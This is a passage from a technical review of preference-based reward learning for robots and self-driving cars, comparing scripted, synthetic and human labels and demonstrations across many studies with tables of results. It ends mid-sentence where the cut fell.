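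Training makes the first part explain the preference and pushes the second part to give both trajectories the same reward. In a simplified version, each trajectory has two numbers, for the size and redness of the cube the robot handles. A large red cube is (0.9, 1) and a small blue one is (0.3, 0). Adding the numbers ranks the large cube higher, but after the colours swap, the large cube scores 0.9 and the small one 1.3. If the reason for the preference points along the size axis, training removes the reward for redness, and the large cube still ranks higher after the swap.

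The method learns its actual representation, so it could in principle encode redness along the "larger" direction. That encoding would be a poor fit, because the same reason appears in tasks where the larger cube is blue.

These are the shares of pairs that the reward functions ranked correctly after the colours swapped:

| Training data | Pick up | Place in bin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for one task | 54% | 83% |
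| Labels for both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, with reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% |
| Both tasks, with reasons used to split the representation | 82% | 94% |

When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, accuracy on the picking-up task was still 78%. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on that task to 91% with reasons, but only to 69% without them. The reward functions that used reasons to split the representation also led to more successful policies.

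When the learner saw camera images instead of exact sizes and colours, reward functions trained on labels for a single task were only 17% accurate on picking up and 5% on pulling, which suggests that they mostly followed colour. Training on all four tasks, with their opposite colours, raised these figures to 53% and 59%, and adding reasons raised them to 96% and 98%. Varying the false cue helps, and a designer who knows about the cue can easily do this. Reasons may be more useful when nobody has noticed the cue. But all the experiments were in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons, which were always correct. People may give incomplete reasons or misjudge why they preferred something.

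Demonstrations can also contain false cues. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement usually appeared with a particular background colour. The Cupid method traced the policy's failures to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

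### Scripted labels compared with a crowd's

Most of these experiments used scripted labellers, whose labels may not match people's. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared scripted and human labels on a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority vote became the label. The scripted labeller chose the clip with the higher total reward. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps and received ten rounds of 100 labels, the last at step 190,000.

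In the first round, the crowd and the scripted labeller judged the same pairs. In the table, a score of 1 means that a policy did as well as one trained directly on the true reward for the same number of steps. Each cell with two scores gives the crowd's first and the scripted labeller's second:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels in the first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.69 | 1.01, 0.96 |
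| Average score up to step 190,000 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Average score after step 190,000 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.60 |

The crowd's labels gave better policies than the scripted labels after one round. The two were then about equal until labelling had ended, when the scripted labels gave better policies. The two sets of labels matched least often for running, but the early scores for running were the closest, so similar results didn't require close agreement between the labels.

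Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain the early advantage. The scripted labeller never declared one, so it always chose between two clips of near-random flailing, however small the difference in reward. Training then pushed their scores apart as if one were clearly better. People often called such pairs equal. (Every tie also counted as a mismatch with the scripted labels, which makes the agreement figures look worse.)

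The late disadvantage is harder to explain. Agreement among the people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 during training, yet the reward functions learned from their labels generalised less well to the skilled behaviour that came later. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful labels are. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave a walking score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be too easy to be very informative.

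As in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari comparison, the measure of success favours the scripted labeller, but that doesn't account for every human failure. For example, the "walk" the robot learned from the crowd was actually a run, with both feet leaving the ground. A majority of 50 votes is also much more reliable than one person's answer, so individual users might do worse than this crowd.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies averaged 78.6 across seven datasets with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference came from two datasets of a simulated walker. On one of them, the score was 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human labels.

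*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports much greater disagreement. In two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, and in its tests with deliberately added errors, performance fell as the error rate approached 50%. But random mistakes would not push the rate past 50%, so unless the excess is due to chance, people were judging the clips by something other than the total reward.

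### Why total reward may not predict preferences

Most scripted labellers, and the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form, assume that people judge a clip by the reward collected within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail, using two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. To fit that preference, a learner that assumes people compare total rewards has to give the second clip the higher total, despite the scrape.

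Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, meaning how much worse the behaviour is than the best available. For a clip $\sigma$ without random events,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies as before, with minus the regret in place of each clip's total reward.

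Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so $V^*$ is −5. In clip B, it drives two steps closer. It has lost 2 points and will lose 3 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip A, it drives two steps away and ends up seven steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives B a 98% chance of being preferred. The summed-reward model gives it 50%, because the van loses 2 points in both clips.

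When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the regret formula so that regret depends on the decision rather than the result. Overtaking on a blind bend would still have high regret even if the driver happened to meet nobody.

Under the summed-reward model, preferences between clips of equal length also don't determine whether the van should finish its journey. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step leaves these preferences unchanged, because the extra points cancel. But the van now gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so the best policy is to drive around forever. The regret model doesn't have this problem, since the change alters which clips are optimal.

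Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people, using a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost smaller amounts for coins, roadblocks and different road surfaces. The researchers taught participants these values as sums of money and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to have understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

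On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model predicted people's preferences better, but neither model predicted them well. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of only about 57% and 54% for the answers people gave.

When the researchers divided the human preferences into small training sets, the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With larger sets, both models always produced them. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random movement.

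The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this model requires too much knowledge of how the environment works and proposes a compromise between the two models. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people judge a clip by its reward plus the value they expect after it ends, so a mistaken belief about what happens next can change the label even if what the person wants stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to bring people's answers into line with the model that the learner uses.

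Longer clips can avoid part of the dispute between the regret and summed-reward models, which agree when two trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no random events. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates labels only for whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which part of a trajectory earned the label. In driving, a clip that ends halfway through overtaking is especially risky, because its total reward omits any collision that follows.

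### Imitating human mistakes

Collecting human labels for every experiment is expensive, so researchers often build typical human errors into a scripted labeller. Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark has five types:

| Error | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Samples its answer from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always choosing the higher total |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps |
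| Mistake | Reverses a label with a fixed probability, such as 10% |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both trajectories are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |

The myopic error can be extreme. If each step counts for 90% as much as the next, the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1% as much as the last.

Even rare errors can do a lot of damage. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports a test in which the stochastic labeller got fewer than 3% of labels wrong. The reward functions trained on its labels stayed accurate on new pairs, but the policies did much worse, and adding more labels at the same error rate seemed to make them worse still. T-REX tolerated a much higher error rate on Hopper, so a method's tolerance for errors in one task is a poor guide to its tolerance in another.

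Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulate disagreement between users as well as labelling errors. They created 30 scripted users for each of four simulated robots. The users scored clips on the same three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, but weighted those qualities differently. Each user labelled 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad. The paper's method sorts users into a few groups, fits a reward function to each group, moves each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, and then repeats the fitting and regrouping. With accurate labels, training one policy for each of three or five groups satisfied users better on average than training one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This mostly held when the five errors affected 16% or 28% of the labels.

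Unlike real users, these users all care about the same three qualities and have no preferences that those qualities can't express. They also skip labels at random, whereas people might skip the clips they find hardest to judge. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

It also matters which pairs the errors affect. Suppose 20% of 2,000 labels about clearance are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right in every kind of scene, and the learner can still find the right preference. If all 400 errors are instead among the 500 pairs filmed from behind, where distances are hard to see, 80% of those labels are wrong. The learner may then infer that people want less clearance in those scenes.

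Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors of this kind at rates of 10% to 40%. In one version, the scripted labeller was more likely to err when two trajectories were similar. In another, its errors depended on how much the trajectories differed in the force at the robot's joints, which can make movement look unstable. A leading method for filtering out wrong labels often did worse on such errors than methods with no filter, probably because consistent errors look like genuine preferences. There were exceptions, such as a simulated walker on which the filter worked better with the force-related errors than with random ones. Language models used as labellers made errors with a similar pattern, so replacing a script with a language model doesn't solve the problem.

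These tests can show that a method is fragile and are useful for comparing methods under known conditions, but passing them doesn't show that a method will work for real users. Each test begins with a reward function that the researchers chose and treats every departure from it as an error. A real user may care about something that the reward function leaves out, or may not have a settled preference at all. A test's overall error rate is also a weak guide to how realistic the test is. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which human labellers disagreed about 25% of the time, but reversing 25% of labels at random would reproduce the amount of disagreement without the reasons for it.

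Without access to the true reward, a designer can still look for many of these biases:

| Source | Typical bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A competent controller with added noise | Good trajectories share a habit, such as approaching from one side | Train a policy on the learned reward and have people compare its behaviour with a good trajectory |
| Separate controllers for good and bad behaviour | An irrelevant difference, such as colour, marks the preferred trajectory | Swap the irrelevant feature and see whether the reward function's ranking changes |
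| Human demonstrations | A movement usually appears with a particular background or object | Trace failures to the demonstrations behind them, then rebalance the data |
| A person's own driving | The person drives less cautiously than they want the car to | Have the person rate several styles without knowing which is theirs |
| A scripted labeller or a rule-based driving score | It ignores what happens after a clip ends and rarely declares a tie | Have people label a sample of the same pairs, with ties allowed, and examine the disagreements |
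| Individual people | They misjudge pairs that look alike or hide an important detail | Repeat some pairs from another camera angle and compare the answers |
| A crowd's majority vote | It hides minority preferences | Fit reward functions to separate groups and test whether they predict new answers better |
| A language model that judges images | It favours what is easy to see | Include pairs that look similar but differ in a measured quantity, such as contact force |

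## Learning quality in robot manipulation

Most experiments that compare synthetic and human demonstrations in robot manipulation train policies to imitate them. Imitation needs better data than learning from comparisons does, so researchers usually discard synthetic demonstrations in which the robot fails. The results therefore show how well a controller's successful demonstrations can replace a person's, and are only indirect evidence about preference learning.

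Few of the comparisons are evenly matched. Park and colleagues had far fewer human demonstrations than generated ones, and *MimicGen* adapted its synthetic demonstrations from human ones.

### Robomimic: one agent, one expert and six people

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of datasets that researchers still use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for instance, tests a learning method on 900 human demonstrations from robomimic.

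The machine-generated data came from a reinforcement learning agent. The researchers saved copies of its policy during training and recorded 300 attempts by each copy, giving 1,500 trajectories for lifting a cube (Lift) and 3,900 for putting a can in a bin (Can). Most copies never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The agent couldn't learn to place a square nut on a rod (Square), even after substantial tuning, so that task has only human data.

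The human operators used smartphones to control simulated robot arms. For each task, one experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill provided 50 each.

The table shows success rates for three ways of learning from these data. Cloning "with memory" means that the policy also takes recent states into account. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings, with successes marked, and makes no new attempts of its own:

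| Task and source | Cloning | Cloning with memory | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65% | 71% | 91% |
| Lift, one expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift, six people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can, machine | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| Can, one expert | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Can, six people | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Square, one expert | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Square, six people | 53% | 78% | 14% |

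Cloning did worse on the machine-generated data than on the human data, even though there was much more of it, probably because it copied the failures too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well successful synthetic demonstrations would have worked. Offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning on the machine-generated data, but worse on the human data for the Can and Square tasks. Good results on data with machine failures may therefore not carry over to data with human mistakes.

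Memory helped most with the six operators' demonstrations of Square. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a person's next movement can depend on what they just did or the device they are using, as well as on what they currently see.

The operators' skill also mattered. On Square, cloning with memory succeeded 66% of the time with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, compared with 39% for the two least experienced. Adding the poor demonstrations to the good ones raised its success rate to 73%, but cut that of ordinary cloning from 59% to 47%.

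In another dataset, an operator recorded two attempts at the Can task from each of 100 starting positions, putting the can in the bin once and tossing it out of reach once. The best of six learning methods trained on these demonstrations succeeded only 75% of the time, although 100 good demonstrations alone are enough for nearly perfect performance. None of the methods compared the two attempts in a pair. A preference learner could, but all 100 labels would concern the same mistake.

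### Fifty synthetic demonstrations against fifty human ones

Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDemo-RL*, ran a much closer comparison, using only successful synthetic demonstrations. An automated "teacher" produced them in four steps:

1. The simulator supplies privileged state, including the exact positions of the objects, and a neural network proposes ways to grasp the target object.
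2. A scripted controller moves the arm through a series of waypoints, such as approach, grasp, lift and place.
3. If the attempt fails, a language model examines the log and images of the failure. It then revises the waypoints or settings such as how deeply the gripper reaches.
4. The teacher repeats this process until it has 50 successes for the task.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) π0.5, a large pretrained robot model that follows written instructions, to copy these demonstrations. They fine-tuned a second copy of π0.5 on 50 human demonstrations per task, with the same amount of training and starting positions from the same distribution. Finally, they trained both copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

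The test covered 29 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The tasks fall into three groups, which vary the spatial arrangement, the object or the goal:

| | Arrangement | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, single attempt | 79.9% | 98.0% | 43.0% | 73.6% |
| Copying synthetic demonstrations | 55.3% | 69.8% | 45.1% | 56.7% |
| Copying synthetic, then reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 98.6% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
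| Copying human demonstrations | 97.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Copying human, then reinforcement learning | 95.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |

Copying synthetic demonstrations worked far worse than copying human ones. The policy that copied the synthetic ones was even less reliable than the teacher that produced them, despite training only on the teacher's successes. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap. During this stage, the robot practised from the same starting positions that the test used. This is common in research with LIBERO but may have inflated the 96.0% success rate.

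### Does awkward motion explain the gap?

On the ten arrangement tasks, the teacher pushed its commands to the limit of the allowed range much more often than people did. Its motion also had more jerk, and the pretrained model predicted its actions less accurately. But its demonstrations of each task varied about as much as the human ones, so a lack of variety is an unlikely explanation.

Kingetsu and colleagues tested whether the awkward motion was to blame by "humanising" the teacher. They limited its speed and rotation to levels measured in people, generated a new dataset and fine-tuned the model on that:

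| | Original teacher | Humanised teacher | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a command near its limit | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Jerk | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Pretrained model's prediction error | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Steps per demonstration | 124 | 153 | 123 |
| Success after copying | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

The humanised teacher closed only 4.9 points of the 42.5-point gap. That gain is uncertain, because the success rate with the original teacher had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across training runs. The pretrained model predicted the new demonstrations slightly better than human ones, so unfamiliar motion can't be the main problem either.

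The researchers suggest that path shape and grasp choice may matter more. In the object tasks, the gap came mostly from three box-shaped objects that didn't suit the teacher's grasp from above. Reinforcement learning made the robot's paths more direct, but 13.3% of frames still had a command near its limit. The robot could therefore become very reliable without learning to move as people do.

### Tasks the robot had never solved

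Synthetic demonstrations were most useful where no human demonstrations existed. LIBERO-PRO alters the original tasks by moving the objects or changing the goal, for example from opening the middle drawer to opening the bottom one. Kingetsu and colleagues fine-tuned models on human demonstrations of the original tasks, then tested them on 57 altered tasks. On 27 of these, the robot failed all 50 attempts.

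Reinforcement learning struggles when every attempt earns a reward of 0, because the rewards don't indicate which actions to make more probable. A few successes are enough for learning to start, even if the robot usually fails.

| | Success, moved objects | Success, altered goals | Tasks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.0% | 29.7% | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.9% | 68.4% | 20 |
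| Copying synthetic demonstrations | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Copying synthetic, then reinforcement learning | 97.8% | 97.1% | 0 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate from zero on ten of the 27 tasks, but reduced it to zero on three others. With 50 synthetic demonstrations per task, the robot had some success on all 27 before reinforcement learning began. On tasks with moved objects, this initial success rate had little effect on the final rate. Tasks that started below 50% ended at an average of 97.0%, and the rest ended at 98.4%.

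These tests used separate starting positions for practice and evaluation, which also makes it less likely that repeated positions explain the 96.0% on the original tasks. But they compare synthetic demonstrations with no new demonstrations. People might have provided equally good or better demonstrations, and the robot had already learned from human demonstrations of the original tasks.

The teacher relied on exact simulator state and on the language model's revisions. Without those revisions, it failed to solve 12 of the 57 tasks in 25 attempts each. It handles only single-step tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing an object, and can't yet open a drawer and then put something in it.

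In preliminary trials on real hardware, a policy trained in a simulated copy of the workspace never succeeded when it relied on real camera images. The researchers then ran the policy in simulation and replayed its movements on the real robot, with the objects placed by hand in matching positions. All 80 replays succeeded, which shows that the arm can carry out the movements but not that the policy can guide it using real camera images.

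### Pre-training on 630,000 synthetic demonstrations

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable result with synthetic data in *InternData-A1*. They generated more than 630,000 successful trajectories, or about 7,400 hours, covering 70 tasks, 227 rooms and four types of robot. Scripted skills such as "pick" and "push" set the waypoints, and a motion planner filled in the movements between them. They also varied the objects, lighting, camera angles and starting positions, and selected each grasp at random from the 40 best candidates.

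Each trajectory cost less than $0.003, so generating the whole dataset would cost under $2,000. It would take about five weeks at the reported rate of 210 hours of data a day on eight graphics cards.

The researchers started from an existing vision-language model and pretrained a robot model on this dataset alone. They compared it with the official version of π0, a predecessor of π0.5 pretrained largely on real-robot data. Both models had the same architecture. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on synthetic data succeeded 60.0% of the time on 49 simulated tasks, compared with 55.0% for the official one. In cluttered scenes, the success rates were 26.5% and 20.0%. A model without this robot pretraining succeeded 23.5% of the time on the 49 tasks and 2.5% of the time in cluttered scenes.

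The two models also performed similarly on nine tasks with real robots. On five fairly ordinary tasks, such as sorting rubbish and handing someone a bottle, the model with synthetic pre-training did better by an average of 6.2 percentage points. That is about nine more successes in 150 attempts, which could be chance. On the other four, which included folding clothes and unscrewing a bottle cap, the results were comparable.

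The comparison concerns only pre-training. The paper doesn't describe the fine-tuning data for the nine real tasks, but those data probably included real demonstrations, because the researchers present transfer without any real data as a separate achievement. The result therefore shows that synthetic data can work well for pre-training, but not that the robot could have learned all nine tasks from synthetic data alone.

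Synthetic datasets also differed greatly from one another. Tian and colleagues pretrained models on three other public datasets and tested them in simulation and on two real tasks:

| Pre-training data | Simulation | Simulation, cluttered | Sorting rubbish, real | Passing a bottle, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternData-A1 (synthetic) | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| RoboCasa (simulated) | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
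| Agibot World (real) | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Open X-Embodiment (real) | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |

RoboCasa's data came from human operators in simulation and automatic variations of their demonstrations. It worked well in simulated tests but poorly on real robots. The researchers attribute the difference to InternData-A1's realistic images and larger size. Variety also seems to matter. Removing the simple pick-and-place tasks, 31% of InternData-A1, lowered success in uncluttered simulation by only one point, while removing the long tasks with several skills, 22% of the data, lowered it by four.

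### Why the two results differ

The synthetic demonstrations in *SynthDemo-RL* fell 41 points short of human ones, while those in *InternData-A1* at least matched real-robot data. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | *SynthDemo-RL* | *InternData-A1* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synthetic demonstrations | 1,450 for the 29 tasks | More than 630,000 |
| When the model copies them | Last, just before the test | First, before fine-tuning on other demonstrations |
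| What they compete with | Human demonstrations of the tested tasks | A large dataset of many other real-robot tasks |
| How the arm follows its waypoints | A simple controller that often reaches its limits | A motion planner |
| Grasps | From above by default | Random choice among 40 good candidates |

The timing probably matters a great deal. If pre-training leaves a model with an awkward way of grasping boxes, later demonstrations can correct it, whereas in *SynthDemo-RL* only reinforcement learning could make such a correction. The human demonstrations there were also a much stronger baseline, because they showed exactly the tasks in the test. Better planning may have helped too, although the results with the humanised teacher suggest that smoother motion wouldn't have been enough. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

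Tian and colleagues also took the model pre-trained on synthetic data and fine-tuned it on either simulated or real demonstrations of four tasks. For sorting rubbish and wiping stains, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping a package on a conveyor belt and picking objects by instruction, the robot needed about 1,600 simulated demonstrations to match 200 real ones. The model had already trained on simulated versions of these tasks, which may have made the simulated demonstrations more effective.

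*Physical AI*, from the same laboratory as InternData-A1, concludes that synthetic pre-training works best when success depends mainly on geometry, as in picking up and placing objects. When friction and contact forces matter, the simulator has to reproduce them accurately, and checking its accuracy requires real data. Tian and colleagues say that tasks such as tying shoelaces are still hard to simulate.

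### Smoother motion than a person's

The jerky movements in *SynthDemo-RL* came from one particular controller, and other controllers move more smoothly than people. In *RDGen*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised straying from a straight path. They then ran it on a real robot and recorded its successes. Because the recordings contained real camera images, a model trained to copy them didn't have to adjust from simulated images to real ones.

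The researchers measured jerk in 20 trajectories from each source and fine-tuned π0 on each kind of data:

| Task and source | Average jerk | Success after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a box, human operator | 2.68 m/s³ | 6 of 10 |
| Putting a cube in a box, RDGen | 0.47 m/s³ | 8 of 10 |
| Putting a bottle in a box, human operator | 5.59 m/s³ | 7 of 10 |
| Putting a bottle in a box, RDGen | 0.57 m/s³ | 10 of 10 |

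The difference in smoothness is clear, but five more successes in 20 attempts could be chance. Zhu and colleagues expect the method to have trouble with precise skills such as folding clothes or tightening screws, for which a suitable reward is harder to write.

### When human demonstrations leave something out

Human demonstrations can also omit a strategy altogether. This happened in the 2026 RoboEval challenge at the Conference on Robot Learning, which tested policies on eight simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, describes the winning entry. The challenge scores each task as

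$$\text{score} = O\,(0.4 + 0.3S + 0.2E + 0.1C), \qquad O = 0.7 \times \text{success rate} + 0.3 \times \text{share of stages completed}$$

where $S$, $E$ and $C$ measure safety, efficiency and coordination. Each reaches its maximum of 1 when the robot does at least as well as the typical successful human demonstration.

One task is to stack two blocks. The rules divide it into three stages, one of which requires the robot to hold both blocks at once. Only one of the 141 human demonstrations completed every stage, because people nearly always stacked the blocks with one arm. A policy that stacked them perfectly with one arm would complete two of the three stages, so $O$ would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.90, and its score could be no higher than that. In another task, closing a box, the rules require the robot to hold the flaps with its fingers, but people pushed them shut, and only two of 99 demonstrations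 completed every stage.

Larchenko first used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the human demonstrations and the policy's own attempts. It reached an average of 0.85 in about two days and was still improving. But it mostly tried small changes in speed, smoothness and movement, which were very unlikely to produce a new way of using both arms.

Larchenko therefore wrote scripted controllers that used privileged state and completed every stage in more than 99.5% of attempts. The controllers randomly varied their speeds, grasp points and pauses, and retried missed grasps. After Larchenko added their demonstrations to the training data, the policy's score first fell, because the policy had to unlearn the human style, and then rose to about 0.97. After further tuning, the final policy scored 0.988 in the organisers' test, which used 1,000 new starting positions per task.

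The improvement can't be attributed to the scripted demonstrations alone, because Larchenko also added examples of recovery from the policy's failures, used much more computing power and tuned many settings, without testing each change separately. The policy also lost some of its ability to recover by grasping again or retrying, apparently because of the scripted data. It had learned this ability from its own messier attempts.

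### From copying to comparing

None of these experiments learned a reward function from comparisons between synthetic and human demonstrations, so the 41-point gap in *SynthDemo-RL* doesn't imply a similar gap in preference learning. The teacher's failed attempts, about one in four, were useless for copying but could have served as the worse trajectories in preference pairs. The closest evidence is Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' finding that simulated failures were competitive with hand-guided ones for improving a reward model.

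The results for tasks the robot had never solved are more directly relevant to preference learning, because it also usually ends with reinforcement learning. A learned reward function may reward partial progress, which would make it easier for a policy to start learning than if only success were rewarded. If it doesn't, the policy may first need to copy a few successful demonstrations, as it did in the hardest of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues tested.

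People may dislike how a robot behaves even when its success rate is high. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of clips of a simulated robot moving cans, in a task based on one from robomimic. Every participant named either safety or efficiency as the top priority, and many also mentioned smoothness or the angle at which the can landed. Some preferences changed as people learned what the robot could do. One participant thought knocking over a can was a serious mistake until the robot picked up a can lying on its side.

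Rewarding only success ignores most of these qualities, which may be why the policy in *SynthDemo-RL* kept pushing its commands to their limits. Comparing trajectories could correct this, but only if they differ in smoothness. The original and humanised teachers would easily provide pairs that do, since switching between them required changing two lines of the settings.

Pairing a machine's trajectory with a person's is riskier. In *RDGen*, the machine's movements were always much smoother on average, and its reward also favoured straight paths. If people preferred the machine's clips, a learner might not be able to distinguish a preference for smoothness from one for straightness. Varying each quality separately within one source would make these preferences easier to separate.

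The block-stacking task shows how the two sources could complement each other. The scripted demonstrations were better under the challenge's rules, but Larchenko thinks the requirement to hold both blocks is somewhat artificial and that a person wouldn't hold both. Doing so also lengthened the robot's movements to 1.06 metres, compared with 0.80 for the typical human demonstration. Showing people both methods would reveal which they prefer. The human demonstrations contain almost no examples of the two-armed method, but a scripted controller can supply as many as the comparison needs.

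## Learning quality in autonomous driving

Recorded driving is much more plentiful than recorded robot manipulation. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, has nearly 487,000 training scenes of nine seconds each. But *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* notes that human logs consist mostly of safe driving that follows the rules, so they seldom contain the worse option needed for a preference comparison. Researchers can't ask drivers to run red lights or brush past pedestrians, so the dangerous option usually has to come from a simulator. Basu and colleagues also found that people may not want a car to drive as they do, so even perfect logs may not show what they prefer.

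### People judging generated drives

All 576 drives in The Reasonable Crowd are synthetic. Helou and colleagues built some of its 92 situations by hand and picked others from a traffic simulator's output, looking for trade-offs between driving rules. Each situation has about six drives, and the other road users move the same way in every drive of a given situation. The annotators, who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, compared 1,682 pairs of drives, with about 24 votes per pair.

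Each drive gets a violation score for each of the 14 driving rules, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the breach. The rules cover collisions, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, giving way, speed, and keeping to the lane and the correct side of the road. Helou and colleagues trained several models to predict the crowd's choice from the differences between two drives' scores. One of them, logistic regression, is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. They also tested a "rulebook", in which experts had ranked the rules by importance without seeing the votes. Under the rulebook, a drive that breaks a more important rule always loses. A small decision tree handled the pairs that the rulebook couldn't rank.

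| Model | All pairs | Votes split 60–40 or closer | Votes more lopsided than 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with a small decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

A linear reward learned from poor synthetic drives came within about five points of the typical annotator's 84% agreement with the pooled judgement. The true gap may be smaller, because each annotator's own votes count towards that judgement. Every test used situations not in the training data.

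Logistic regression and the random forest both made a serious error that these averages don't show. In one pair, one car hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, but both models chose the collision with the pedestrian. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision, so the training data included some. The rulebook gets this pair right because it ranks harm to pedestrians above everything else, but its strict ranking gets another pair wrong. All 14 annotators who saw that pair preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook chose the close pass because it ranks driving on the correct side above clearance.

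The votes also helped the researchers find that people cared about comfort and about giving way at pedestrian crossings, which the 14 rules didn't properly cover. But the dataset has no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Helou and colleagues also didn't train a car on any of the learned models, and the robot-feeding experiment showed that accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy.

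### Comparing only drives that obey the rules

The scoring rule of Karagulle and colleagues gives positive scores to lawful drives and negative scores to unlawful ones. It expresses each traffic rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay below the limit" or "eventually stop". Each condition has a margin at every moment, which is positive if the car meets the condition and negative if it doesn't. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, while over time "always" takes the smallest margin and "eventually" takes the largest. The result is the drive's score.

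Learning a person's preferences means multiplying the margins by positive weights. Suppose that, while a pedestrian is crossing, a car must stay behind the crossing and below a speed limit. The margins are its smallest distance from the crossing, in metres, and the smallest amount by which it stays under the limit, in metres per second:

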